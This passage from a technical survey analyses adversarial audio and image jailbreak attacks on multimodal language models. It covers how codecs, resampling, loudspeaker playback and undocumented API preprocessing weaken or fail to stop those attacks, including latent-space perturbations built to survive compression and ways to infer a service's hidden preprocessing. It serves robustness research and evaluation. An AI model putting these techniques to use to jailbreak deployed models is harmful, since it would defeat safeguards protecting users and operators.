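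Audio perturbations also tend to span many steps. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack with a budget of 0.01, which lets each sample move by up to 328 steps. If a perturbation uses that whole budget, the typical rounding error of 0.289 steps is less than 0.1% of the perturbation, compared with nearly 4% for an image perturbation of 8/255. The measured error of 1.76 × 10⁻⁵ equals one step divided by √3, the value expected from truncation. The conversion therefore probably dropped fractions instead of rounding them, but the error is still tiny compared with 0.01.

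Rounding matters only for the quietest attacks. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) tested budgets as small as 0.0001, or 3.3 steps, where rounding would add an error of about 9%. If the clean recording is already on whole steps, rounding erases any change smaller than half a step, as it does in images.

When someone sends the recording through a messaging app, a call or a streaming service, software usually compresses it with a lossy codec and decodes it at the other end. The model's processor then changes the sample rate, often to 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz). A sampled signal can only represent frequencies up to half its sample rate. An attacker can therefore perturb a 44.1 kHz music file at any frequency up to 22.05 kHz, but resampling to 16 kHz removes everything above 8 kHz. If the software instead discards samples without filtering first, a 10 kHz tone reappears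 at 6 kHz, the audio version of the aliasing that occurs when images shrink.

A file's sample rate can change what an attack's filter settings do. Gupta and colleagues tried to hide perturbations from listeners by filtering out everything between 40 Hz and 20 kHz, roughly the range of human hearing. Their files had a sample rate of 16 kHz, so they contained nothing above 8 kHz, and the filter left only the sounds below 40 Hz. The resulting attacks succeeded on 36.7% of prompts with one recording and 11.7% with another. Unoptimized random noise reached 8%, so the 11.7% result is weak evidence that the hidden perturbation had any effect.

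Next, the processor cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and measures the energy at each frequency. It groups the frequencies into bands that are wider at higher frequencies, as in human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each band's energy. The encoder receives these logarithms as input. Qwen2-Audio, an open audio language model, uses 128 bands.

The logarithm makes quiet parts of a recording sensitive to small changes. If the perturbation has as much energy in a band as the recording, the band's value rises by about 3 decibels. If the recording has 100 times more energy there, the same perturbation adds only 0.04 decibels. An optimizer can therefore use small perturbations to cause large changes in quiet bands, such as the upper frequencies of much ordinary speech. Codecs keep the least detail in these bands, which may be one reason compression defeats many attacks.

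### How codecs allocate bits

A 16-bit recording at 24 kHz takes up 384 kilobits per second (kbps). Opus, a codec common in calls and voice messages, can reduce that to 128 kbps (a third) or 16 kbps (one twenty-fourth). MP3, AAC and the music mode of Opus cut the sound into short frames, convert each frame into frequency coefficients and round those coefficients. JPEG does the same with blocks of pixels, but it uses one set of rounding steps for the whole picture, while an audio codec chooses them frame by frame.

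MP3 and AAC base this choice on an estimate of what a listener can hear. A loud sound can make a fainter one inaudible, especially at a nearby frequency, an effect called masking. The codec can round coarsely wherever the recording will mask the error. Attackers therefore face a tradeoff, because the codec can distort a perturbation most where listeners are least likely to notice it.

At very low bitrates, a codec may drop the upper frequencies completely. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus at 16 kbps cuts off at about 4 kHz, half the frequency range available to a model that takes audio sampled at 16 kHz.

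A neural codec replaces the fixed transform with trained networks. EnCodec is the best known in this research. Its encoder turns each second of sound into 75 frames of 128 numbers, called latent values. The codec then replaces each frame with the closest entry in a learned table, encodes the remaining error with a second table, and so on. A decoder network rebuilds the waveform from the chosen entries. Using fewer tables lowers the bitrate but leaves a larger error. Because both networks were trained on ordinary sound, they are likely to reproduce speech and music much better than an unusual pattern of tiny sample changes.

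### Compression as a defence

The idea of using compression to remove audio attacks predates audio language models, and Roh and colleagues trace it to two papers on speech recognition. In 2020 Andronic and colleagues found that re-encoding recordings as MP3 removed perturbations aimed at the speech recognizer DeepSpeech. *WaveGuard* (2021) used the same fragility to detect attacks. It processes a recording, transcribes the original and the processed version, and flags the recording if the transcriptions differ.

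In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) optimized waveform perturbations against an audio language model, then applied processing that the optimizer had not included. EnCodec was the most effective defence. The attack's success rate was 0% at four of the five bandwidth settings and 50% at the fifth.

Noise reduction worked much less well on the same files. Spectral gating, which suppresses sound below an estimated noise level, left the attack's success rate at 70% at full strength and 100% at every weaker setting. Full-strength noise reduction did stop all recordings of the attack played through a loudspeaker.

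These results apply to an attacker who did not expect the defence. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that someone who knows about such processing could design an attack to get past it, and Roh and colleagues tried this within a year.

### An attack inside a codec's own representation

Roh and colleagues' method, CodecAttack, converts a harmless recording into EnCodec's latent values, adds a bounded perturbation to them and decodes the result back into sound. The optimizer adjusts the perturbation until the target model is likely to produce a chosen sentence. During part of the optimization, the sound also passes through Opus at a randomly chosen bitrate, using expectation over transformation and a straight-through estimator (a later section explains both).

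The tests covered three open models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. The recordings were requests to a bank's voice agent, interviews with underqualified job applicants, and music for classifiers that look for AI-generated or copyrighted tracks. An attack counted as successful only if the chosen text appeared word for word in the answer, ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation. The table gives the ASR for two of the tasks at the main perturbation budget:

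| Model and recordings | No compression | Opus 128 kbps | Opus 32 kbps | Opus 16 kbps | MP3 128 kbps | AAC 128 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, banking speech | 88% | 88% | 50% | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, banking speech | 82% | 82% | 62% | 36% | 82% | 66% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, banking speech | 44% | 48% | 14% | 2% | 38% | 0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, AI-music check | 97.5% | 100% | 60% | 17.5% | 95% | 85% |
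| Qwen2.5-Omni, AI-music check | 95% | 92.5% | 47.5% | 22.5% | 85% | 65% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, AI-music check | 97.5% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 2.5% | 95% | 65% |

At 128 kbps, Opus barely weakens the attack, and MP3 weakens it only slightly more, although the optimization never included MP3. Roh and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 85.5% on Opus at moderate bitrates, but Audio Flamingo 3 gave the attacker's chosen answer in only 48% of banking tests and 36% of English interview tests at 128 kbps. For Mandarin interviews, success rates were 21% to 29% across the three models. Weighted by the number of recordings, the published rates at 128 kbps average 85.8% without the Mandarin interviews and 77.9% with them, so the 85.5% average probably excludes them.

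The tables do not include a clean baseline, which would show how often unperturbed audio produces the attacker's target output. That rate is presumably close to zero for a banking command that must appear word for word. It is less certain for the music check, because a model might judge some unperturbed tracks to be human-made, which is the verdict the attacker wants.

The perturbation is also loud. On banking speech, it is typically about half as strong as the original recording. The speech remains intelligible, with an intelligibility score of 0.90 out of 1, but its sound quality is only about 1.7 on a standard scale that runs to roughly 4.5. On the music for the copyright test, the perturbation is as strong as the music itself. Roh and colleagues think a casual listener would not find the music obviously corrupted, but they report no listening test. Halving the perturbation budget raises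 the quality score on banking speech to 2.6 and lowers the attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio without compression from 88% to 58%.

### Does the latent space make the difference?

To find out why the attack survives, Roh and colleagues built a comparison attack that perturbs the waveform directly. It had the same optimizer, number of steps and exposure to Opus, and the two attacks distorted the recordings about equally. Both targeted Qwen2-Audio with the same 50 banking recordings:

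| Compression | CodecAttack | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 16 kbps | 10% | 2% |
| Opus 24 kbps | 44% | 18% |
| Opus 32 kbps | 50% | 16% |
| Opus 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| Opus 192 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| MP3 32 kbps | 8% | 10% |
| MP3 64 kbps | 74% | 22% |
| MP3 192 kbps | 90% | 22% |

The waveform attack's success rate never exceeds 26%, and Roh and colleagues conclude that robustness to codecs comes from the latent space rather than the optimization procedure. The comparison shows that CodecAttack is much stronger for the same amount of distortion. It is harder to tell whether CodecAttack loses less to compression, because the comparison omits the waveform attack's success rate on uncompressed audio. That rate could have been about 90%, in which case even light compression removed most of the attack's success, or about 26%, in which case the attack was already weak before compression.

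The results across bitrates somewhat support the second possibility. When the bitrate drops from 192 to 24 kbps, the waveform attack's success rate falls by about 30%, from 26% to 18%, while CodecAttack's falls by half, from 88% to 44%. These ratios are rough because, with 50 recordings, 26% is only 13 successes. Testing the waveform attack on uncompressed audio would settle the question.

CodecAttack's success at low bitrates also depends on including Opus in the optimization, not only on perturbing the latent values. When Roh and colleagues left Opus out on the AI-music check, the attack succeeded every time on uncompressed audio, slightly more often than the full version. At 32 kbps and below, its ASR was 0%, compared with up to 60% for the full version.

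Their other explanation is that CodecAttack puts more of its perturbation's energy below 4 kHz, where codecs allocate most bits (88.4%, compared with 70.1% for the waveform attack). Within any one frequency range, Opus distorts the two perturbations about equally. The decoder itself produces most of CodecAttack's low-frequency concentration, since random changes to the latent values also end up almost entirely below 4 kHz. This convincingly explains the losses at 16 kbps, where Opus removes the higher frequencies. It explains less at 192 kbps, where Opus keeps far more of them and the gap between the attacks is still 62 points.

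### The AAC results

AAC nearly eliminates the attack on banking speech for Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, but on Qwen2.5-Omni the attack still succeeds 54% to 66% of the time. On the first two models, attacks hidden in music survive AAC far better than attacks on banking speech. The gap is not consistent on Qwen2.5-Omni, where the success rate at 128 kbps is 66% for banking speech, 65% for the AI-music check and 84% for the copyright test. Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to masking, arguing that the bass in music raises the masking threshold, so AAC preserves the perturbation underneath.

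This seems doubtful, because a codec can normally round more coarsely when the threshold is higher. A simpler possibility is that loud passages keep a perturbation from being rounded away, as textured areas do in a JPEG image.

The results at different bitrates also cast doubt on coarse rounding as the cause. On Qwen2-Audio with banking speech, the ASR is 2% at both 64 and 192 kbps. Roh and colleagues also found that AAC shifts the encoder's output by 0.103 times as much as the attack did, whether the bitrate is 96, 128 or 192 kbps. If coarse rounding caused this shift, doubling the bitrate should have reduced it. A fixed effect of the AAC software, such as a filter or a small time shift, would fit better, but the paper does not test for one.

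The ratio of 0.103 means that AAC undoes or distorts only about a tenth of the attack's effect on the encoder, which is surprisingly little given that the attack success rate falls from 88% to 2%. The optimized sound may be at a narrow minimum of the loss, like the image attacks that failed after rounding.

### What remains untested

CodecAttack shows that a defender can't rely on Opus or MP3 at ordinary bitrates to stop an attacker who has planned for compression. Roh and colleagues perturb EnCodec's latent values before EnCodec rounds them to table entries, then test the finished recordings on Opus, MP3 and AAC. They don't pass the recordings through EnCodec at a low bitrate, which was the defence that worked for Sadasivan and colleagues, so their work doesn't contradict that earlier result.

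The attacker in these tests has white-box access to the model. Perturbations optimized for one of the three models did not work on the other two, so the results are weak evidence of how the attacks would perform against commercial services whose weights are secret. The bank scenario involves a phone line, but the tests omit G.711, a standard telephone codec that Roh and colleagues list among the likely channels. Each test applies a single codec, but a real recording may go through several.

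They repeated the copyright test with two other neural codecs, Mimi and DAC, on 19 recordings. Both versions succeeded on 7 of the 19 without compression and on the same number after Opus compression at 128 kbps. The DAC version had better sound quality, at 3.16 on the same scale. Although the test was small, this result is evidence against Roh and colleagues' view that an attack must be clearly audible to survive a codec.

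At least one attack survived compression before CodecAttack. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested its attack with MP3, AAC and added noise, although Roh and colleagues list it as having no codec test. When the attacker controlled the whole recording and asked for something harmful, these steps lowered the ASR, but it stayed above 20%. A prompt counted as a success if any of ten attempts worked.

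In a second scenario, the attacker plays a sound after another person's harmless question to make the model give a fixed rude reply. The ASR stayed above 90% whichever step the researchers applied. This attack has no limit on perturbation size, and in its basic form the added sound is a voice that openly tells the model what to say. Clear speech survives compression, as letters in a picture do, because people need to understand it. Chen, Song and colleagues note that some of these recordings worked even without a perturbation, though they excluded such cases from the success rates.

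### Which frequencies an attack needs

If an attack depended on one narrow range of frequencies, a defender could filter it out and an evaluator could predict which codecs would stop it. Chen, Kim and colleagues looked for such a range in AdvWave-P, an attack that adds a perturbation to the whole waveform. They attacked Qwen2-Audio with 520 spoken harmful requests. The ASR was 0.8% for the clean recordings and 76.7% with the perturbation. They then removed parts of the perturbation while leaving the speech unchanged:

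| Change to the perturbation | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Remove one of eight bands, spaced according to human hearing | 5% to 29% |
| Remove one of eight bands with equal energy | 7% to 16% |
| Weaken the whole perturbation to lose as much energy as one band | 75% to 79% |

Removing the top band reduced the attack's success the most, but that band also contains the most energy, and energy alone predicts almost the whole ranking. The result is therefore weak evidence that the attack depends on high frequencies. When each band holds the same energy, removing any of them stops most of the attacks. A different judge model scored the last two rows, so small differences between rows mean little.

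Weakening the whole perturbation looks harmless compared with removing a band, but it is also a much smaller change. Removing a band with an eighth of the energy changes the perturbation by 35% of its length, while scaling the whole perturbation down to lose the same energy changes it by only 6.5%. Chen, Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison by removing the same amount of energy from the same number of frequency components, scattered at random. This also did heavy damage, though less than removing a continuous band, especially at low frequencies.

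The attack therefore seems to need nearly all of its parts. That would make it fragile under any codec that removes the upper frequencies, as Opus does at 16 kbps, but the study did not test a codec. A real filter would also change the speech, which could affect the model's answer in either direction.

An attacker who knows which frequencies will survive can optimize the perturbation again using only those. In a pilot with 20 prompts, perturbations limited to about half of the frequency components, chosen at random, had an average ASR of 86%, compared with 95% for the full range. Perturbations limited to one or two of the eight bands reached at most 40%. The random components were scattered across the whole range, so the pilot did not test the loss of everything above 4 kHz. CodecAttack's results at low bitrates suggest that some attacks can still work under that limit.

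Gupta and colleagues found that filtering barely changed the average success rate of their attacks. They optimized recordings to make the model SALMONN produce abusive text, then tested nine of them before and after several kinds of processing. The average attack success rate was 30.0% before processing. A filter that kept only a middle range of frequencies raised it by 1.5 points, while noise removal lowered it by 9.4 points and short dropouts lowered it by 7.2. They do not state the filter's cutoff frequencies, so it may have kept most of the perturbation. Results also varied a lot between attacks, and one gained 16.7 points after filtering.

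How the clean speech is prepared also matters. Chen, Kim and colleagues generated theirs with a commercial service that returned MP3 data, which they saved with a ".wav" extension. The speech had therefore been through a lossy codec before the attack began. An evaluator needs to check how a file is encoded instead of trusting its name.

### Loudspeakers and microphones

Playing an attack aloud is a different test from compressing it. Sound reaches a microphone directly and as echoes from walls and furniture, and the loudspeaker and microphone both alter its tone. These effects are close to linear, like resizing an image, so the recording is the sum of the altered speech, the altered perturbation and background noise. An echo at half strength that arrives 1 millisecond late halves a 500 Hz tone but makes a 1,000 Hz tone 50% stronger. The balance between frequencies changes with the room and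 the position of the microphone.

A codec gives the same output every time for the same file and settings, so an attacker can test in advance exactly how it will change the audio. The attacker can't do this for sound played in an unfamiliar room, and the phone or computer that records the sound may also compress it.

In Gupta and colleagues' tests, recording the attack with a phone weakened it more than any of the digital steps, lowering the average ASR from 30.0% to 12.8%. The retained effect is 0.43 if the clean baseline is zero, or 0.22 if the baseline is the 8% for random noise both before and after recording.

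Chen, Song and colleagues got much better results by including simulated echoes from many rooms in the optimization. They played the attacks through a smart speaker and recorded them with a phone in a room with ordinary background noise. When the attacker controlled the whole recording, the attack success rate on Qwen-Audio was 88% at 2 metres. When the attack followed another person's question, the rate was 100% or 70% at 1 metre, depending on where the two loudspeakers stood. Without the simulated echoes, attacks that followed another person's question never worked, even though their perturbations could be as large as the file format allowed.

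Distance still weakened the attack. At 3 metres, 30% to 70% of prompts succeeded at least once in ten attempts, depending on the model, but only 22% to 44% of individual attempts succeeded. The attack's success rate had stayed above 90% after MP3 and AAC compression, so success on compressed files does not reliably predict success across a room.

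## Preprocessing inside deployed APIs

OpenAI and Anthropic publish exact rules for when their services shrink an image, and Google publishes how many tokens an image may take up. All three publish much less about how their software computes the new pixels. An evaluator can therefore often predict the size of the image that reaches a commercial model, but not its exact pixel values. This makes failed attacks hard to interpret, because the service may have erased the perturbation, or the perturbation may have reached the model intact and been unable to fool it.

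### Size limits and detail settings

According to its image guide as of 20 October 2026, OpenAI divides pictures into patches of 32 × 32 pixels and limits their number based on a setting called "detail". For GPT-6 Astra, low detail fits the picture within 512 × 512 pixels and high detail allows 2,500 patches. Original detail, the default, keeps the uploaded size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. Several older models, such as GPT-4.1, use tiles instead. For these, OpenAI first fits the picture within 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, then shrinks it until the shorter side is at most 768 pixels, and charges for each 512-pixel square needed to cover it.

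Anthropic uses patches of 28 × 28 pixels. According to Anthropic's *Vision* (24 November 2026), models from Claude 4.7 onwards accept images of up to 4,784 patches, with a long side of up to 2,576 pixels. Older models accept up to 1,568 patches and a long side of up to 1,568 pixels. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* (8 November 2026) includes code that computes an image's exact size after shrinking. The service then pads the right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28 pixels.

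Google's *Media resolution* (17 October 2026) gives the size of a preprocessed image in tokens, the units that the language model processes, but not in pixels. On Gemini 3 and 4, an image takes up about 280 tokens at low resolution, 1,120 by default and 2,240 at the highest setting.

For a square picture of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, the published rules give these results:

| Model and setting | Picture after resizing |
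|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 2,048 × 2,048 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | 1,600 × 1,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 512 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 1,600 × 1,600 |
| GPT-4.1, default | 768 × 768 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,932 × 1,932 |
| Older Claude models | 1,092 × 1,092 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | size not given (about 1,120 tokens) |

The same file can therefore keep its full size or shrink by a factor of four along each side, depending on the model and one optional setting. A paper that reports results on "GPT-6 Astra" without stating the detail setting omits a fact that could determine whether a fine perturbation survives.

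Many research attacks use much smaller images. A 336 × 336 pixel image is below every OpenAI and Anthropic limit in the table, and OpenAI states that it does not enlarge small images. Anthropic does not pad an image of this size, because 336 is a multiple of 28. If the published rules are complete, neither company resizes the image, so resizing can't explain a failed attack.

An API may reject a very large image before it reaches the model. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 × 6,000 image sent to GPT-5.6. At original detail, the image needs 35,344 patches, which exceeds the limit of 30,000, so the service rejects it. At high detail, the service shrinks it to 2,500 patches and accepts it. An evaluation script that counts every error as a failed attack would count the rejection too, inflating the model's measured robustness.

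Anthropic lets developers choose, for each image, whether the service shrinks or rejects it if it is too large. If a developer chooses rejection and the image gets an answer, the service has not resized it, though it may still have padded it, converted its format or corrected its orientation. The service always rejects oversized screenshots that an agent returns to Anthropic's computer-use tool, so the developer's own code has to shrink them first. In tests of attacks on such agents, the resizing method may therefore depend on the application and not on Anthropic.

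### What the guides leave out

OpenAI's image guide and Anthropic's two guides don't specify which interpolation method the service uses or whether it applies antialiasing. Anthropic's sample code suggests Pillow for developers who resize images themselves, but the service may use something else. These choices can affect a perturbation more than the exact image size does. As the section on resizing showed, a pattern can keep its full strength through bilinear resizing without antialiasing but lose almost 90% of it with antialiasing.

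Both companies accept PNG, JPEG, WebP and GIF files. Saving an image in one of these formats can change it before upload, since GIF allows only 256 colours per frame and JPEG discards detail. Anthropic uses only the first frame of an animated GIF, so a person who watches the animation may see content that the model never receives.

A list of accepted formats does not show what the service does after decoding a file. Anthropic mentions format conversion without naming the new format. Converting to PNG would preserve 8-bit pixel values, whereas converting to JPEG would add a round of lossy compression. OpenAI's guide does not mention recompression. An evaluator who uploads a PNG therefore cannot rule out lossy compression after the file arrives.

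Transparency can change a picture far more than compression does. A PNG can store an opacity value for each pixel, and software that needs an opaque picture has to fill in a background or discard the opacity. A grey pixel with a value of 128 and an opacity of one half becomes about 192 on a white background and 64 on a black one, but stays at 128 if the software ignores the opacity. Filling in either background also halves any perturbation at that pixel. Black letters on a fully transparent background are readable if the software fills in white and invisible if it fills in black. None of the three guides describes which of these methods the service uses. Saving test images without an opacity channel avoids this uncertainty.

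Colour profiles are a smaller source of uncertainty. A profile defines which colours the stored numbers represent. Pure red in the common sRGB standard, for example, is roughly (234, 51, 35) in a file that uses the wider Display P3 standard. Software that applies the profile converts those values back to (255, 0, 0), but software that ignores it passes on a duller red. The conversion changes neighbouring pixels in similar ways, so it would usually rescale a perturbation instead of erasing it. Rescaling could still defeat an attack as sensitive as the one in *Seeing No Evil*, which mostly failed after a 10% cut in brightness and contrast.

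OpenAI and Anthropic state that their models do not receive a file's metadata, where profiles are stored. But software may use the metadata before the model receives the file. Anthropic's orientation correction is probably an example, because cameras normally record a photo's orientation in metadata.

### Audio input to Gemini

A 2025 version of Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API* states that Gemini merges all channels into one and "downsamples audio files to a 16 Kbps data resolution". The quoted phrase is ambiguous because Kbps is a unit of data rate, whereas downsampling normally means lowering the number of samples per second.

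In woodstick's *About gemini audio input*, a developer asked on Google's forum whether the figure of 16 kilobits per second meant 2,000 samples per second at 8 bits each. The reply confirmed that Gemini merges audio channels but didn't specify the sample rate or bit depth. The developer's arithmetic is correct, but audio with 2,000 samples per second would contain nothing above 1 kHz and would lose much of what makes speech intelligible. Gemini can transcribe speech, so Google more likely meant either 16,000 samples per second or lossy compression at 16 kilobits per second.

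The difference between conversion to 16 kHz and compression to 16 kbps matters a great deal to an attacker. Open audio models commonly convert recordings to 16 kHz, so an attack optimized on one of them should lose little from that step. Compression to 16 kbps is far more damaging, and even the attack that Roh and colleagues built to survive compression lost more than half of its success at that bitrate. The API's preprocessing may also have changed since 2025. The same guide gave 32 tokens per second of audio, and *Media resolution* now gives 25.

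Sound inside a video may be processed differently from a standalone sound file. Flipp_Fuzz's *Is audio in videos really processed at 1Kbps and not 16Kbps?* quotes Google's documentation as specifying one video frame per second and single-channel audio at 1 Kbps. A forum reply defended the 1 Kbps figure as a deliberate choice for efficient analysis. If both numbers are correct, an audio attack that works as a sound file could fail when the same sound is part of a video.

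Google also widened the range of audio formats it accepts on 28 August 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation. The new list includes Opus, M4A, WebM and L16, which is uncompressed 16-bit audio. It also includes A-law and μ-law, the two encodings of the G.711 telephone standard, which Roh and colleagues did not test. The sender can therefore avoid lossy compression before upload, but the list does not show what Google converts these files into.

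### Apps, APIs and cloud hosts

Anthropic's guide lists different image limits for Claude on different platforms. The claude.ai app accepts 20 images per message, while the API accepts 100 or 600 per request, depending on the model. Each image can be up to 5 MB on Amazon Bedrock and 10 MB on the API, both measured after base64 encoding, which makes a file about a third larger. For the version Google manages on its cloud, the guide lists 5 MB in one place and 10 MB in another.

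Google's audio limits vary too. The 2025 API guide allowed 9.5 hours of audio per prompt. Google's *Audio understanding (speech only)* gave a limit of about 8.4 hours and one file for Gemini 2.0 on its cloud platform. When Google added audio uploads to the Gemini app, Search Engine Journal reported limits of 10 minutes for free users and 3 hours for subscribers.

These rules determine which files a service accepts, but they don't show whether the app, the API and the cloud host resize or compress an accepted file in the same way. For example, an app could shrink a photo on the user's phone before upload, and there would be no reason to mention this in an API guide. The limits can also change the attack indirectly. An uncompressed colour picture of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels takes up 12.6 MB, and a noisy perturbation makes lossless compression less effective. A tester whose PNG exceeds the Bedrock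 limit may switch to JPEG and weaken the attack before upload.

Results from one route therefore may not hold for another. For example, Trail of Bits had to identify each system's resizing method separately, even though several were Google's.

### The cost of ignoring an unknown preprocessor

Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses by ignoring such hidden steps. They attacked ResNet-18, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. Attacks that use only the predicted label start from a picture the classifier already gets wrong and move it closer to the clean picture while keeping the wrong label, so a stronger attack ends with a smaller perturbation. The researchers ran each attack on 1,000 images with 5,000 queries per image and reported the best of several settings.

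The table shows the mean L2 norm for HopSkipJump, the strongest of their attacks that accept any wrong label. The processing-unaware version ignores the preprocessor and the processing-aware version uses knowledge of it:

| Step before the classifier | Processing-unaware | Processing-aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | not applicable |
| Centre crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resize, 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
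| Bicubic resize, 1,024 to 224 pixels | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resize, 1,024 to 224 pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The bilinear result corresponds to the sevenfold increase mentioned earlier, for which the paper's introduction gives slightly different figures.

Simple arithmetic explains the nearest-neighbour result. Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels keeps one pixel in about 21 and discards the others. An attack that does not know which pixels survive spreads its changes over all of them. The L2 norm adds up squares, so the surviving part has only 224/1,024 of the original norm. To deliver a perturbation of 3.6 to the classifier, the attack needs

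3.6 × 1,024/224 ≈ 16.5,

which is the measured value. The same factor predicts the results of all seven attacks in the paper to within about 5%. For the crop it gives 3.6 × 256/224 ≈ 4.1, close to the measured 4.2. The classifier has not become any more robust, because the attack spends most of its distortion on pixels that the classifier never receives.

Bilinear resizing adds a second loss because each new pixel is a weighted average of four old ones, so irregular changes partly cancel. If the perturbation is as irregular as random noise, the averaging removes about another third of its norm. This raises the predicted requirement to about 24.8, again close to the measured 25.5.

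For crops and resizes, the preprocessing-aware attack first alters an image at the classifier's input size, then computes the smallest change to the full-size image that produces the same input. This restores the attack's original strength for cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, but not for bilinear resizing, where the attack has to change several pixels to move their weighted average. With four equal weights, the smallest change that moves the average by 8 levels is 8 levels in each pixel, which has twice the L2 norm of an 8-level change to one pixel.

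Rounding and JPEG need a different attack method, because their output can't take arbitrary values. The aware attack applies the step to its own test images before sending them, so that it tries only changes that survive it. It then needs a smaller perturbation than against the classifier without preprocessing (1.5 instead of 3.6 for JPEG). This is probably partly because coarse rounding can enlarge a small change that crosses a rounding boundary. Another possible reason is that compression alone pushes some pictures towards a wrong label. In this test, JPEG looks like a good defence against attackers who don't know about it, but it seems to help those who do.

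Knowing the preprocessing helped an attack less when several steps were combined. Sitawarin and colleagues tested an attack that has to produce a chosen label against a chain that resized images from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped them to 224 and rounded to 8 bits. The attack needed 122.4 without knowledge of the preprocessing and 97.9 with it, compared with 19.1 against the classifier alone. Their claim that this knowledge restores an attack's full strength therefore holds for some single steps but not for this chain, which is closer to a real pipeline.

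### Working out the preprocessor from labels

An attacker who does not know the preprocessor can sometimes infer it. Sitawarin and colleagues first search for two images that differ by one level in one pixel value but that the system labels differently. Nearly any further change to the pair that reaches the classifier will make the system give both images the same label.

They then guess a preprocessor, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and alter both pictures in ways that this preprocessor would erase. If the guess is correct, the classifier receives the same inputs as before and neither label changes. If it is wrong, some of the alteration probably reaches the classifier and changes a label. Repeating the test with new alterations makes it unlikely that a wrong guess passes by chance.

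They tested this on ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, drawing ten at random for each experiment and checking the inferred preprocessing against the published settings. Identifying a resize took 48.7 queries on average when the candidates were sizes and methods that several models use, and 632 when the output could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels. The number of queries varied widely between models. An attacker needs to identify the preprocessing only once per system, and this takes few queries compared with the 5,000 that the attacks used on each image.

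The method would be much harder to use on a service that returns variable text. It assumes the same picture always gets the same label, but a language model usually samples its words, so repeated queries can give different answers. Suppose an answer changes by chance 10% of the time, and the attacker tests a correct guess with five pairs of pictures. The chance that all ten answers stay the same is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, so the attacker would reject the correct guess in roughly two out of three attempts.

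Repeating each query many times and counting the answers would generally help, but less so near a decision boundary. Two images that differ by one level will produce almost the same mix of answers, so there may be no clear pair to start from. The attacker's list of guesses must also include the true preprocessor, and a service with tiles, padding and an unknown resizing library has far more possible combinations than a typical classifier.

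Rounding also makes query attacks on real services harder. Many of these attacks estimate a useful direction by sending slightly different versions of a picture. If the service accepts only 8-bit files, rounding removes changes smaller than half a level, and the attacker learns nothing from the query. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a test change spread evenly over it needs an L2 norm of about 0.76 to reach half a level. At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, it needs about 3.5. A change of that size is nearly as large as the whole perturbation that HopSkipJump needed against the bare classifier, and is far too coarse for finding the best direction.

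### Does failure on an API mean that processing erased the attack?

When an image works on an open model and fails on a commercial one, the service's preprocessing may have destroyed the perturbation, but there are at least three other possible explanations. Attributing the failure to preprocessing requires evidence that the image would have worked on the commercial model if it had arrived intact, which nobody outside the company can test directly.

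The most likely explanation is poor transfer between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) optimized jailbreak images on open models and tried them on others, using more than 40 models. The images worked on the models they were optimized for, even when one image was optimized for several models at once, but had little or no effect on other models. Transfer was not much better between models that shared a vision encoder or language model. It partly succeeded only between very similar models, such as two training stages of one model or models with slightly different training data.

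The jailbreak images in these experiments failed even though no commercial service had processed them. Different input sizes can't be the main reason either, since models with the same vision encoder would normally use the same size. A jailbreak image sent to an unrelated commercial model can therefore be expected to fail whether or not preprocessing changes its pixels. In a smaller test on audio, the perturbations of Roh and colleagues also did not transfer between three open models.

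A small test makes it even harder to tell whether preprocessing or poor transfer caused an attack to fail. If 5% of attack images would succeed when the service left every pixel unchanged, a test of 20 images would still have a 36% chance of producing no successes.

Safety filters are another possible cause. A service can block an input before it reaches the model, or block the model's answer. OpenAI, for example, states that its system blocks CAPTCHAs. A refusal that reads like ordinary model output may come from such a filter. The perturbation could then have reached the model and worked, but the attack would still count as a failure. Filters matter most for jailbreaks, because an attack that only makes a model misdescribe a harmless photo gives them little to detect.

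A service can also change its model and preprocessing together between two tests. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the default detail setting from high to original. A 2,048 × 2,048 picture sent with no setting therefore arrives at 1,600 × 1,600 on the earlier model and at full size on the later one. In October 2025, Anthropic shrank any picture with a long side above 1,568 pixels. Its newer models now accept a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot unchanged, while the older ones still receive it at 1,456 × 819. If an attack works on one model and fails on its successor, the new weights, new filters or new image size could be responsible. Published preprocessing rules may also be inaccurate. In *Strange image token counting with gemini-2.0-flash*, a developer reports token counts that did not match Google's stated tiling rule.

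Some perturbed images do affect commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The attack makes a model describe one picture as if it were another. It uses open vision encoders, without access to the commercial model's weights. At each step, it resizes a random crop of the picture and alters the picture to bring the crop's encoding closer to the target picture's.

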